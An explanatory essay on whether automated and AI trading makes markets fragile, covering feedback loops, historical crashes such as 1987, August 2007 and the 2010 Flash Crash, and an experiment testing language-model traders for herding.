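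A market can also look healthy for years while it gets more fragile, because the multiple grows faster as *k* rises. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the multiple from 2 to 2.5, which would be hard to notice, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 takes the multiple from 5 to 10. In a real fall, *k* changes because margins rise, stop-losses sit at particular prices and bargain-hunters wait for lower ones. The formula is therefore useful for understanding the loop, but not for forecasting how far a price will drop.

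None of the ingredients of *k* is a human bias, and curing investors of the disposition effect could even raise *k*.

### Selling before the others do

A trader who isn't forced to sell may still want to sell before others do. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, 2024) centres on this problem. When a shock hits, a financial institution has to decide whether to stay in the market or get out, and the best choice depends on what it expects other institutions to do.

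For example, imagine two funds that own the same asset and finance it with short-term loans. This is what one fund ends up with, in millions of dollars:

| | The other fund holds | The other fund sells |
|---|---|---|
| This fund holds | 100 | 60 |
| This fund sells | 95 | 80 |

If both hold, both do best. But if one holds while the other sells, the price drops, the holder's lenders withdraw and it is left with 60. A fund should therefore sell if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other will. Each fund may know that the asset is sound, and that the other fund knows this too, and still sell because it isn't sure what the other fund expects.

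Faster selling makes the problem worse. Suppose selling takes all day, so a fund that waits until the other starts to sell can still get out with 90 instead of 60. Then holding is the better choice however likely the other fund is to sell. If the other fund can finish selling in less than a second, a fund that waits gets only 60. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a crisis which used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours when AI makes the decisions. They also argue that the same programs may well steady the market after small shocks, which they can absorb at a profit, but destabilize it after large ones, when survival depends on getting out early.

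Di Maggio (2015), in *Market Turmoil and Destabilizing Speculation*, reached a similar conclusion from a different model. In this model, speculators sell when prices fall, hoping to buy back at a lower price, although the income from the asset has not changed. Prices swing more when traders can find a counterparty more easily, even though easier trading would count as an improvement in ordinary times.

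Fast programs do not always rush to sell. A fast trader with cash can also buy sooner, and both funds in the example would hold if each had learned from experience that the other nearly always holds. But large shocks are rare, so a program has little experience of what the others do in one.

### Do markets need people's limits?

Hall suspects that people's limits keep markets resilient. This goes further than these arguments because it would apply even without borrowing or runs. His speech contains the parts of an argument for it, which fit together roughly as follows.

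Each trader has a different, incomplete view, so the market as a whole does better than any individual in it, and when one group is wrong, others can trade against it. Hall calls this diversity and redundancy. Redundancy is spare capacity, meaning traders and strategies that seem unnecessary in calm times. He borrows the idea from the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz, who found that natural ecosystems tend to have a similar balance between efficiency and the reserves that let them survive a shock.

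The last premise is that money moves to the best performers, which Hall has seen happen. Early in his career he raced other people to trade on American employment figures, and no sensible person now thinks they can beat computers at this. If firms come to agree on the best way to build a trading model, and the models can process all the available data, nobody will have a financial reason to fund a different approach. Nearly all the traders in the market would then share one opinion, and the market would have no alternative to rely on when that opinion is wrong.

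Replacing traders with more accurate ones can make a share's price less accurate if the new traders all make the same error. Suppose the price is the average of 100 people's estimates of the share's value, and each estimate is typically off by $10. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the price is typically off by only $1. If 100 copies of a program that is typically off by $3 replace these people, the errors are identical and don't cancel, so the price is typically off by $3.

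The comparison depends heavily on assuming that people's errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the human price is typically off by about $3.30, and the machine price is more accurate. The evidence on human traders gives reason to doubt independence. The disposition effect leads most investors to err in the same direction, and tired analysts drift towards the consensus. The traders in the Long-Term Capital Management episode were also all human.

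The premise about money is also open to question. When everyone trades on the same model, a trader who notices something the model leaves out can profit from it without competition, so she has a financial reason to be different. Hall's argument holds only if the incentive to look for new ideas is weaker than the temptation to borrow more and keep trading on the old one. Theoretical work by Froot, Scharfstein and Stein supports him. It shows that traders with short horizons may all study the same information, even information unrelated to fundamental value, because it pays to know what the others are about to learn.

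### Why trading needs noise

In his 1986 essay *Noise*, Fischer Black gave a different reason for thinking that a market needs its worse traders. He argued that noise makes financial markets possible but also imperfect. If everyone who traded a share did so because of information, anyone who received an offer would have to wonder what the other side knew, and would usually do better to refuse it. Noise traders, who trade without such information, give informed traders someone to trade with.

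The prices a market maker would quote show the effect. Suppose a share is worth either $90 or $110, with equal odds, and informed traders know which. If informed traders place 10% of the orders and the rest are random, a market maker breaks even by selling at $101 and buying at $99. If half of the orders are informed, the prices become $105 and $95. If all of them are, the market maker must charge $110 and pay $90, so informed traders have nothing to gain from trading and liquidity would disappear, even if every trader were calm and rational.

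Removing bias would not remove all the noise. People sell shares to pay for a house, and pension funds sell them to pay pensions. Those orders carry no information about the companies, and they would exist even if flawless programs placed them all. Black's argument shows that a market needs some uninformed trading, but that trading need not come from mistakes. More noise is not always better, either. De Long and his colleagues stressed in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, the 1990 version of their paper on noise traders, that unpredictable noise discourages rational traders from correcting a wrong price.

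### Could machines be just as diverse?

Hall accepts that traders without bias could give a stable market. Even if programs replaced every human trader, he says, the new market might be as varied as the old one. The programs could learn from different data, their builders could choose different training settings, and their owners could ask for good performance over a day or over a decade. Two copies of the same model might trade in opposite directions if one manages a pension fund and the other follows short-term trends. Researchers can measure how much models differ in practice, but they can't work it out from theory.

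Differences of opinion would not be enough to make the market stable, though. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example, the speculators knew that the share was cheap and still couldn't buy it. Programs with different views of fundamental value will all sell at the same time if they have similar borrowing limits or stop-losses. Hall recommends strict loss limits for every trading program, but he also names shared stop-loss practices as a cause of correlated selling. Both points are reasonable, because a limit that protects one firm from its own program also increases *k* for everyone else.

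## What has earlier automated trading done to real markets?

Programs have traded in real markets since the 1980s. On ordinary days, they have mostly made trading cheaper and prices more accurate. Most of the damage came in a few short episodes when many programs sold or stopped buying at the same time.

### Trading costs in New York

Automated trading on the New York Stock Exchange grew quickly between 2001 and 2005, and trading got cheaper. But so much else changed in those years that one may not have caused the other. *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) better isolates the effect of automated trading by studying a change in how the exchange published quotes. Until 2003, clerks on the exchange floor typed in each share's best bid and ask, and they could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced autoquote, software that published a new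 quote whenever the order book changed, which gave trading programs more up-to-date prices to react to.

The exchange switched six large companies' shares to autoquote on January 29, 2003, over 200 more in the next two months, and the rest on May 27. On any day that spring, the researchers could therefore compare shares that had switched with shares that hadn't, while the same news affected both.

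In the largest fifth of companies, electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) rose by about half after the switch. In the 2008 version of the paper, Hendershott and colleagues measured the cost of trading as the gap between the price a trader got and the midpoint between the best bid and ask. For these companies, that cost fell by 0.17 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). Someone who bought 1,000 shares at the group's average price of $45.90 saved about 78 cents, when the average cost over the five years was roughly $17. Over a day's trading, the savings came to about $1,900 for each company's stock. The two smallest fifths of companies showed no reliable change, perhaps because most of them switched on the last day, which left little to compare them with.

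Trading costs fell because market makers lost less money to better-informed traders. Suppose a market maker is bidding $100 for a share when the wider market drops and the share becomes worth $99.90. A quick trader can sell to the market maker at $100 before the bid changes, and the market maker loses 10 cents. A program that cancels its old bid in time avoids this loss, so it can quote a narrower gap between bid and ask.

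Hendershott and colleagues expected competition between programs to lower market makers' earnings too, but earnings per trade rose. They suspect that only a few firms had good programs at first and could keep part of the saving. They also warn that they studied a quiet period when share prices were mostly rising. Some market makers stopped answering their phones in the crash of 1987, and the owners of trading programs might similarly switch them off when prices plunge.

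### Similar programs in the currency market

The New York researchers could not see which orders came from programs, so they inferred automated trading from the number of messages. EBS, an electronic platform where banks trade currencies with one another, recorded whether a person or a computer had placed each order. It first allowed automated trading in 2003. By the end of 2007, a computer was on at least one side of nearly 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading and about 80% of euro-yen trading.

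Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014), in *Rise of the Machines*, used these records to test whether the programs acted alike. They could not see anyone's strategy, but two programs that are both trying to buy euros at the same moment can't trade with each other, so programs that act alike should trade mostly with people. The table illustrates this with an invented market where programs post 30% of the prices and start 30% of the trades.

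| Who posted the price, and who traded on it | Share of trading if matching is random | Share if programs often act alike |
|---|---|---|
| Person, person | 49% | 45% |
| Program, person | 21% | 25% |
| Person, program | 21% | 25% |
| Program, program | 9% | 5% |

With random matching, programs and people both trade on people's prices 2.3 times as much as on programs' prices (21 divided by 9 for programs, 49 divided by 21 for people), so dividing the programs' ratio by the people's ratio gives 1. In the last column, the ratios are 5 and 1.8, which gives 2.8. In the real data, the result was above 1 on more than 95% of days for all three currency pairs.

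This doesn't quite prove that the programs were the ones acting alike. If programs trade with each other less than chance predicts, people must too, so people crowding to one side could be the cause. Chaboud and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2013 draft but think similarity among the programs is the more likely cause. Traders had told them that programs in those years used only a few strategies, and the measure was highest for euro-yen, where one of those strategies was most common.

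That strategy is triangular arbitrage. If a euro costs $1.50 and a dollar costs 100 yen, a euro should cost 150 yen. If it costs 151, a trader can buy euros with dollars, sell them for yen, change the yen back into dollars and keep a profit of about 0.7%. Real gaps are far smaller. In 2003 and 2004, a gap worth at least a hundredth of a percent was open about 0.5% of the time. By 2007 that share had fallen to 0.03%. Gaps were rarest when the programs acted most alike. Many programs making the same trade closed a gap faster than a few would, so their similarity made prices more accurate.

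Similarity between programs didn't seem to make prices jumpier either. Chaboud and colleagues measured how well each five-second price change predicted the next, since prices that repeatedly overshoot and reverse are partly predictable. More automated trading reduced this predictability, and more similarity had no clear effect. In a 2009 version of the study, they also looked at volatility over the whole day. They estimated that a typical month's growth in automated trading would lower the euro-dollar rate's annual volatility from 6.8% to 6.7%, though most of their estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

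According to the published abstract, similarity did no harm, "at least not on average". The events of August 16, 2007, described in the 2009 version, show why that qualification matters. Many funds had borrowed yen at low interest rates to invest in other currencies, a strategy called the carry trade. That day they rushed to get out, selling dollars to buy back yen. The yen rose sharply at about 6 a.m. and again at noon, New York time. Both times, the programs as a group were selling dollars aggressively, while people were buying and selling in nearly equal amounts. In the afternoon, people began to buy dollars and partly reversed the move.

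Trading programs that behave alike can therefore help when they are closing a price gap and do harm when they are all leaving the same position. People can do the same harm without programs. In October 1998, before EBS allowed automated trading, the yen rose about 7% against the dollar in one day as traders abandoned the carry trade.

### When a price jumps

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold a position for long. Many of them act as market makers without any duty to keep quoting prices, so they may stop when other traders most need them. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examines whether this happens during the most extreme short-term price moves in individual shares.

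On average, these firms traded against extreme price moves, buying when slower traders were rushing to sell. But they did this only when a single share was moving, and they took more liquidity than they supplied when several shares jumped at once. The study found little evidence that they caused the moves.

A likely reason for the difference is that a firm buying one falling share can cover its risk by selling something similar that hasn't fallen. When everything falls together, the firm has nothing left to cover the risk with, and its losses on different shares add up. This is bad for financial stability because many shares fall at once in a crash. A researcher who looked only at single shares would miss this and conclude that fast traders are a dependable source of liquidity.

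Even the favourable half of the result is disputed. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 1.5-second crashes in 74 Nasdaq shares between 2008 and 2010. They call the fast traders' behaviour ambiguous overall, but one measure, the balance of traders' buying and selling, showed that fast traders made the crashes significantly worse and slower traders helped prices recover. The two studies define an extreme move differently, so both results could be correct for the moves studied.

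### October 1987: portfolio insurance

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6%, its largest one-day fall ever. Much of the blame went to portfolio insurance, a formula that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses.

In a simple version, a fund has $100 million and doesn't want to end up with less than $80 million. It keeps three times the gap between its current value and $80 million in shares, so it starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the fund is worth $94 million and the gap shrinks to $14 million. The fund can now hold only $42 million in shares but has $54 million, so it must sell $12 million, or more than a fifth of its shares. It has to sell more if prices fall further.

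This is reasonable for one fund, which can expect to find buyers near the last price. But by 1987, investors were using such formulas for $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, according to the Brady Commission, which investigated the crash for President Reagan. The Dow fell about 10% between Wednesday and Friday of the week before the crash. The commission calculated that the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales in response, but that the funds had sold less than $4 billion by Friday evening.

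The market therefore opened on Monday with a large backlog of sales that had to be made at any price. Other traders knew about the formulas and sold ahead of them, much like the speculators who buy ahead of trend-followers in De Long and colleagues' model. The insured funds mostly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market. They sold about $4 billion of these that day, over 40% of the volume excluding floor traders dealing for themselves. Futures became cheaper than the shares they represented, so arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which spread the selling from Chicago, where the futures traded, to New York.

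The sellers owned different things and had different views, but they all followed the same rule, which was to sell when prices fell. The rule therefore added a lot to the selling loop's *k*. Programs did the calculations, but people still placed most of the orders.

There is good reason to doubt that the formula explains the whole crash. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 national stock markets and found that 19 of them fell by more than 20% that October, although few investors outside the United States used portfolio insurance. The insured funds' sales were also small compared with the total value of American shares. Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland offered an answer to this second objection in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990). (Leland had helped to invent portfolio insurance.) In their model, modest selling by formula can cause a crash if other investors mistake it for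 selling by people who have bad news, and so lower their own estimate of what shares are worth. Portfolio insurance is therefore a good explanation for how fast American shares fell that Monday, but it does little to explain why share prices fell around the world.

### August 2007: the quantitative funds

Twenty years later, some quantitative hedge funds lost large sums within a few days while the wider stock market looked almost normal. The funds used computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds of others to sell short. (To sell a share short is to borrow it, sell it and buy it back later, which earns money if the price falls.) Because the two groups of shares were about equal in value, a rise or fall in the whole market made little difference to the funds. They earned money if the shares they bought did better than the shares they sold short.

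Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggested that the losses began when one or more large funds closed their positions in a hurry. They thought a firm with several kinds of investments had probably lost money elsewhere, needed cash, perhaps for a margin call, and sold its shares because they were easy to sell.

When the first fund closes its positions, a second fund with the same holdings loses on both its purchased shares and its short sales. The first fund sells the shares it had bought, and their prices fall by, say, 2%. It buys back the shares it had sold short, and their prices rise by 2%. If the second fund has $10 million of its own money, $40 million of purchased shares and $40 million of short sales, it loses $1.6 million, or 16% of its money, even though the average share price hasn't changed. It may then have to close positions too, causing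 losses for a third fund.

The funds kept their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and sold short the ones that had done best. Without any borrowing, it lost nearly 7% between Tuesday, August 7 and Thursday, August 9, then gained almost 6% on Friday. A reversal that fast suggests the companies' values had not changed. A fund that had borrowed heavily might have had to sell on Thursday, missing the recovery.

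The simulation also shows why funds were borrowing so much. The strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, so a fund needed about ten times as much money in the trade to earn the same profit. Hall describes this process, in which traders borrow more as a crowded strategy becomes less profitable.

In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to date the selling more exactly. They found a first burst on August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on August 6, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. The selling started with financial companies and with shares that were cheap relative to the companies' accounting value, which models often choose for that reason. From August 8, firms that normally made markets in these shares also pulled back for a time, so the remaining sales moved prices further.

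In this episode, the funds' models had picked many of the same shares. Each fund had built its own models, but the builders had read the same research and used the same data. No program had to copy another or malfunction for the losses to occur. Khandani and Lo inferred this explanation from simulations and public prices; they didn't have the funds' own records and never identified the first seller. But the explanation fits the pattern of losses well, and it is hard to think of company news that would hit both halves of these portfolios for three days and then reverse on the fourth.

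### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points, recovered most of that within minutes and ended the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US share and futures trading, published a joint investigation that September. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, recalled in his statement *Crash Cart* that markets were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers.

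At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm that wanted protection against a fall in share prices started a program to sell 75,000 index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set it to sell an average of 9% of the volume traded, which Benefits Canada describes as an attempt to limit its effect on the market. The program took no account of price or time, and it finished selling in about 20 minutes. The firm had previously taken more than five hours to sell a similar number of contracts, using several programs and some human judgment.

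The 9% rule contained a feedback loop. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program following it sells about 900 in the next. If they start passing the same contracts back and forth and volume jumps to 50,000, the program sells about 4,500, even though there may be no more real buyers than before. The regulators warned that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity when prices are very volatile (reprinted in Misunderstood Finance, *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010*, 2010).

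| Time | Events in the futures market, from the regulators' report |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers, and build up about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. The price falls by about 3% in four minutes. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price falls another 1.7%. |
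| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds. When trading resumes, the price steadies and then recovers. |

Just before the pause, buyers' orders in this market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, in case the data were wrong or the losses grew too large. People then had to decide whether to restart them. With few real bids left, some sell orders met one-cent placeholder bids, which market makers had posted only to meet a formal duty to quote. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, worth about $40 each, briefly traded at one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

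Accounts still differ on what the high-frequency traders did. In a 2013 draft, Chaboud and colleagues report that a 2011 paper by Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun found that these traders didn't trigger the crash, but contributed to it by pulling out as conditions got harder. *The Flash Crash*, the version of that paper published in 2017, instead stresses that the most active of them didn't change how they traded when prices fell. They had always bought small amounts and sold them again quickly. According to the regulators, the 16 high-frequency firms in the futures market rarely held more than 3,000 contracts between them that day, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Heavy trading on ordinary days had made the market look better able to take a large order than it was.

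The cause is in dispute too. CME, the company that runs the futures exchange, objected that the firm's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while it was selling, and that it sold more than half of its contracts after the price had begun to recover. In 2015, American prosecutors charged another trader, Navinder Sarao, with helping to cause the crash. His program had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. But he had used the same trick on many other days without causing a crash, and he had turned the program off a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen point to a third factor, a breakdown in the arbitrage that normally ties the futures to a fund tracking the same index, which meant that buyers in one market could not absorb the selling in the other.

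These explanations are compatible, because a large sale does more harm in a market that is already weak for other reasons. They could all be true even if the programs had different strategies and holdings. The firms reacted similarly to falling liquidity, reducing their positions or stopping trading when prices moved too fast.

### Knight Capital

A single faulty program can also do a lot of damage, but of a different kind. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, started using new software to handle small investors' orders. A technician had copied the new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. On the eighth, a setting in the new system switched on an old, unused function instead. Engineers had moved the code that stopped this function when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders.

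The SEC found that Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. While trying to fix the problem, staff initially made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Closing the positions cost the firm over $460 million. It survived only because investors rescued it, and it merged with a competitor the next year.

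The SEC found that Knight had helped to move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, but the market as a whole was hardly affected. Other firms' programs did not have the fault, so they could profit by trading against Knight's mistaken orders. In 1987, 2007 and 2010, by contrast, the firms that might have bought were under the same pressure as the sellers.

The effect of automated selling on recent market falls is less clear. In April 2025, shares in large American companies lost about a tenth of their value in two days after the government announced new tariffs. Programs did much of that trading, but they also do much of it on calm days, and the tariffs were real news about future profits. Showing that programs made the fall deeper would require records of who sold and why, like those behind the 2010 report. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of such records for a fall in 2025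 or 2026.

### How much of this applies to agents that learn?

The programs in this record followed rules that people wrote, or made statistical forecasts that people built into rules, and people often supervised them. So the record is only indirect evidence about learned trading agents, and it is more useful for some questions than others.

The record of earlier automated trading is most useful for predicting when learning agents will be forced to sell. Lenders and owners set the borrowing limits and stop-losses that force a program to sell, and they can set the same ones for an agent that learns.

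The benefits on ordinary days are less certain to carry over. In New York, they came from programs that updated their quotes faster than a person could type. A small program trained by reinforcement learning could do this, but a language model often takes seconds to answer, which is far too slow. Language-model traders are more like the quantitative funds, which chose what to own over days or weeks, so whether they choose the same shares as one another matters more than their speed.

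Learning could also change how a program behaves in a crisis, for better or worse. The selling program of 2010 kept selling as the price collapsed because nobody had programmed it to consider the price. An agent that had learned from the cost of its own trades might have slowed down. But it would have learned mostly from ordinary days, when high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, so it might have learned the same bad rule. An agent in the market of 1987 could have learned to profit by buying when the insured funds had pushed prices too low, or by selling before those funds did.

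A crash caused by learned agents would probably be harder to explain afterwards. Investigators took nearly five months to publish their account of the Flash Crash, even though they had the trading records and the sellers' rules, and people still argue about it. Knight's engineers could find the old function in their code, but a learned policy has no equivalent line of code, so investigators would have to test the agent to work out what it was responding to.

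The currency trading platform EBS labelled each order as coming from a person or a computer, which let researchers estimate how alike the programs were without knowing anyone's strategy. The same method would still work for learned agents if exchanges labelled their orders too, and researchers could then run the test without waiting for a crisis.

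## Do language-model traders follow the crowd less than professionals?

Language-model traders herded less than finance professionals in the same trading game, but the professionals hardly herded either. Traders herd when they ignore their own information and trade with the majority. This can make a market fragile, because herding can push a price far from fundamental value based on very little information. Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, ran the game with 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) later gave it to four language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*.

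### The game

Eight traders take turns trading one asset. It starts at a value of 50, and news then makes it worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. Nobody knows which until the end, but each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A white signal means the asset is probably worth 100, and a blue one means it is probably worth 0.

In each of eight rounds, a computer picks one trader, who can buy or sell one unit, or do nothing. The others see the trade but not the signal behind it. A computerised market maker raises the price after a purchase and lowers it after a sale.

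Before learning whether their signal is good or bad, all the traders state what they would do at the current price in each case. This makes herding directly observable. A trader who would buy either way is ignoring the signal, which economists call an information cascade. Buying either way counts as herding if most earlier traders bought, and as contrarian trading if most of them sold.

Hansen and Lee call it "rational" to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. Ignoring the signal sometimes earns more, so "following the signal" is a clearer name.

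### When it pays to follow the crowd

The game has two main versions. In the first, everyone knows that there has been news and that every trader has a signal. The market maker treats each purchase as evidence of a good signal and raises the price sharply, from 50 to 70 after one purchase and to 84.5 after two. Herding is never a profitable strategy in this version, because the price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed and only the trader's own signal is new. For example, a trader with a bad signal after two purchases can reason that it cancels one of the two good ones, which leaves the asset worth 70 on average. That is less than the price of 84.5, so she should sell.

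In the second version, there is only a 15% chance of news. Without news, the asset stays at 50 and everyone trades at random, buying, selling or doing nothing with equal probability. With news, 95% of traders have a signal and the rest trade at random. The market maker doesn't know whether there has been news, so it puts the chance that any given trader is informed at 0.15 × 0.95, or 14.25%. On its reckoning, the probability that the next trader buys is

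- 0.1425 × 0.7 + 0.8575 × ⅓ = 0.386 if the asset is worth 100
- 0.1425 × 0.3 + 0.8575 × ⅓ = 0.329 if the asset is worth 0.

The first number is 1.173 times the second, so each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 1.173. After two purchases, the odds are 1.38 to 1 and the price has risen only to 57.9.

A trader with a signal knows more than the market maker, because receiving one means there has been news. She puts the chance that an earlier trader was informed at 95%. The same calculation gives her probabilities of 0.682 and 0.302, so each purchase multiplies the odds by 2.26. Two purchases raise them to 5.1 to 1. If her own signal is bad, the odds fall to 2.2 to 1, and she should value the asset at 68.6. That is 10.7 more than the price, so she should buy despite her bad signal.

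| After two purchases | Fast-moving price | Slow-moving price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 84.5 | 57.9 |
| Value to a trader with a good signal | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| Value to a trader with a bad signal | 70.0 | 68.6 |
| Best choice with a bad signal | Sell | Buy |

Herding is rational when a trader can expect to earn more by following the crowd than by using her own signal, and irrational when she can expect to earn less. Both kinds hide information from the market, because a purchase reveals nothing about a trader's signal if she would have bought regardless of it. Suppose the asset is worth 0 but the first two traders both get good signals, which has a 9% chance if both are informed. They buy, and the traders after them should then buy too, even those who correctly get bad signals. In theory this cascade eventually ends, because the price slowly rises until a bad signal is again a reason to sell.

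### How people and models played

Hansen and Lee used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. All eight traders in each market were copies of the same model. Each copy received the rules, the price, the record of trades, and its own earlier decisions and stated reasons. The models played four sessions of each version, as the professionals had done in groups of eight.

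| Share of decisions | People, fast price | Models, fast price | People, slow price | Models, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Act on one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade on either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Do nothing on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Sell on good, buy on bad (error) | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

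Hansen and Lee summarise the third row as showing that cascades made up 0 to 9% of the models' decisions and around 20% of the people's. But only some of the human cascades were herding. In a revised draft with the same title, Hansen and Lee (2026) estimated that people herded in about 5% of decisions when the price moved fast and 6% when it moved slowly. In the other human cascades, people traded against the majority, or there was no majority to follow. The models never herded, so the gap in herding between models and people was only five or six percentage points.

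Even that estimate is rough, because Hansen and Lee didn't have the record of earlier trades at the time of each person's decision and had to simulate it. Their simulation implies that people did some contrarian trading in the slow-moving market, but Cipriani and Guarino reported that such trading had disappeared there.

Other research also suggests that people rarely herd when the price responds to trades. In *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider tested the same theory online with more than 6,400 people, including 267 consultants at an international firm. They found that a flexible price prevented herding, but that contrarian trading distorted prices. So it was easy to herd as little as the professionals did.

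The models also differed widely from one another. When the price moved fast, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71%, but Nova Pro did so in only 38% and Claude 3.5 in 37%, both below the professionals' rate. When Hansen and Lee ran ten sessions instead of four, the models' average rate of following the signal in the fast-moving market fell from 61% to 45%, and their cascades rose from 9% to 20%. The new figures are almost identical to the human ones. Hansen and Lee say that their main conclusions still hold. This is true for herding, because every one of those cascades went against the majority. But the evidence that models use private information more than people do when the price moves fast is weak.

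### Why the models ignored the crowd

The models' explanations suggest that most of them didn't herd because they ignored other traders' decisions when valuing the asset. In the slow-moving market, about 99% of the explanations from the two Claude models valued the asset from the signal alone, at 70 if it was good and 30 if it was bad. Hansen and Lee gave an example in slides from November 2025. After four purchases and one sale, the price had reached 61.77. Claude 3.7's explanation was that the asset was worth 30 with a bad signal, so it should sell. If it had taken the earlier trades into account, it would have valued the asset at 83 on average, even with a bad signal.

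This rule explains much of the difference between the two markets. A trader following it values the asset at 70 after a good signal and at 30 after a bad one. When the price moves slowly, it nearly always stays between those values, because purchases have to outnumber sales by six to push it past 70. The trader then always buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one, which looks like perfect discipline. When the price moves fast, it reaches 70 after one purchase, and a trader with a good signal sees no profit in buying. After two purchases it is 84.5, and the trader sells whatever the signal. The same mistake therefore produced both the models' contrarian trades and their lack of herding.

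Llama 3's explanations, by contrast, rarely contained this calculation and mentioned earlier trades more often, but it still followed its signal in every decision when the price moved slowly. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its decision. They also had Claude 3.7 classify the explanations, including its own. Still, the Claude models' explanations fit their trades well.

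The instructions made exact calculation impossible, because they left out the 15% and the 95% and described the market maker only as setting prices as if it were probably dealing with uninformed traders. But a rough count would have been enough. Two purchases suggest two good signals, a bad signal cancels one of them, and the asset is worth about 70. The models didn't make this count even in a third version of the game, where the price stayed at 50 throughout. They followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions there, although following the crowd would have been more profitable in 38% of them.

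*Information Cascades* (2005), a study of over 1,500 decisions, found that traders from the Chicago Board of Trade were better than students at judging the quality of public signals. A trader who can tell how much other people's trades reveal will sometimes follow them for good reason. The language models followed the crowd less partly because they lacked this skill.

### When the prompt recommended herding

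A firm that used a language model to trade would try to make it more profitable, so Hansen and Lee ran the game again with advice. Whenever they calculated that herding would be profitable, they wrote in the prompt that it was "optimal to follow the herd" and specified whether to buy or sell. In the slow-moving market, cascades rose from 0% to 59% of decisions.

Hansen and Lee concluded that the models were reluctant to herd, because on average they herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was optimal in 82%. The results for individual models suggest otherwise. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 ignored their signals in every round for which the prompt recommended it, and Claude 3.7 did so in nearly every one. Only Nova Pro was reluctant, making the recommended trade when its signal agreed and not trading when its signal disagreed. The average is also low because some of the other models' cascades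 occurred when there was no majority to follow or went against the majority.

Some of the advice seems to have been wrong. After a single purchase in the slow-moving market, a trader with a bad signal should value the asset at 49.2, but the price is 54.0, so herding can't be profitable in the second round. Yet for three of the four models, the paper counts herding as optimal in 87.5% of decisions, which is every round except the first. This part of the experiment tests how readily models obey a prompt more than it tests their judgment. The result still matters for real markets, because one added sentence made three models abandon their own information. If a trading service with many customers put a similar sentence in its prompt, their agents could all follow the crowd.

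In their revised draft, Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 markets of 100 rounds each to see how such trading would affect prices. The simulated traders made each kind of decision about as often as people or models had in the experiment. The table gives the distance between the final price and the true value in the slow-moving market, on the scale from 0 to 100.

| Traders | Median error | Largest error |
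|---|---|---|
| Models without advice | 0.19 | 4.57 |
| People | 0.37 | 78.24 |
| Half people, half models without advice | 0.19 | 34.53 |
| Models with advice | 0.04 | 99.99 |

The advised models usually produced the most accurate price, but in a few runs an early string of wrong signals started a cascade and the price ended up at the wrong extreme. The models without advice gave up some profit by ignoring the crowd, which made the price safer. This is small-scale evidence against the claim that better traders make a more stable market. But the simulation assumes that traders' signals are independent, so it can't show what happens when many models make the same mistake.

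### When red meant good news

The white and blue signals carry little meaning in finance. Hansen and Lee also tried green for good and red for bad, which made little difference on average. They then made red good and green bad and explained this in the instructions, so a program that applied the stated rules would have traded exactly as before.

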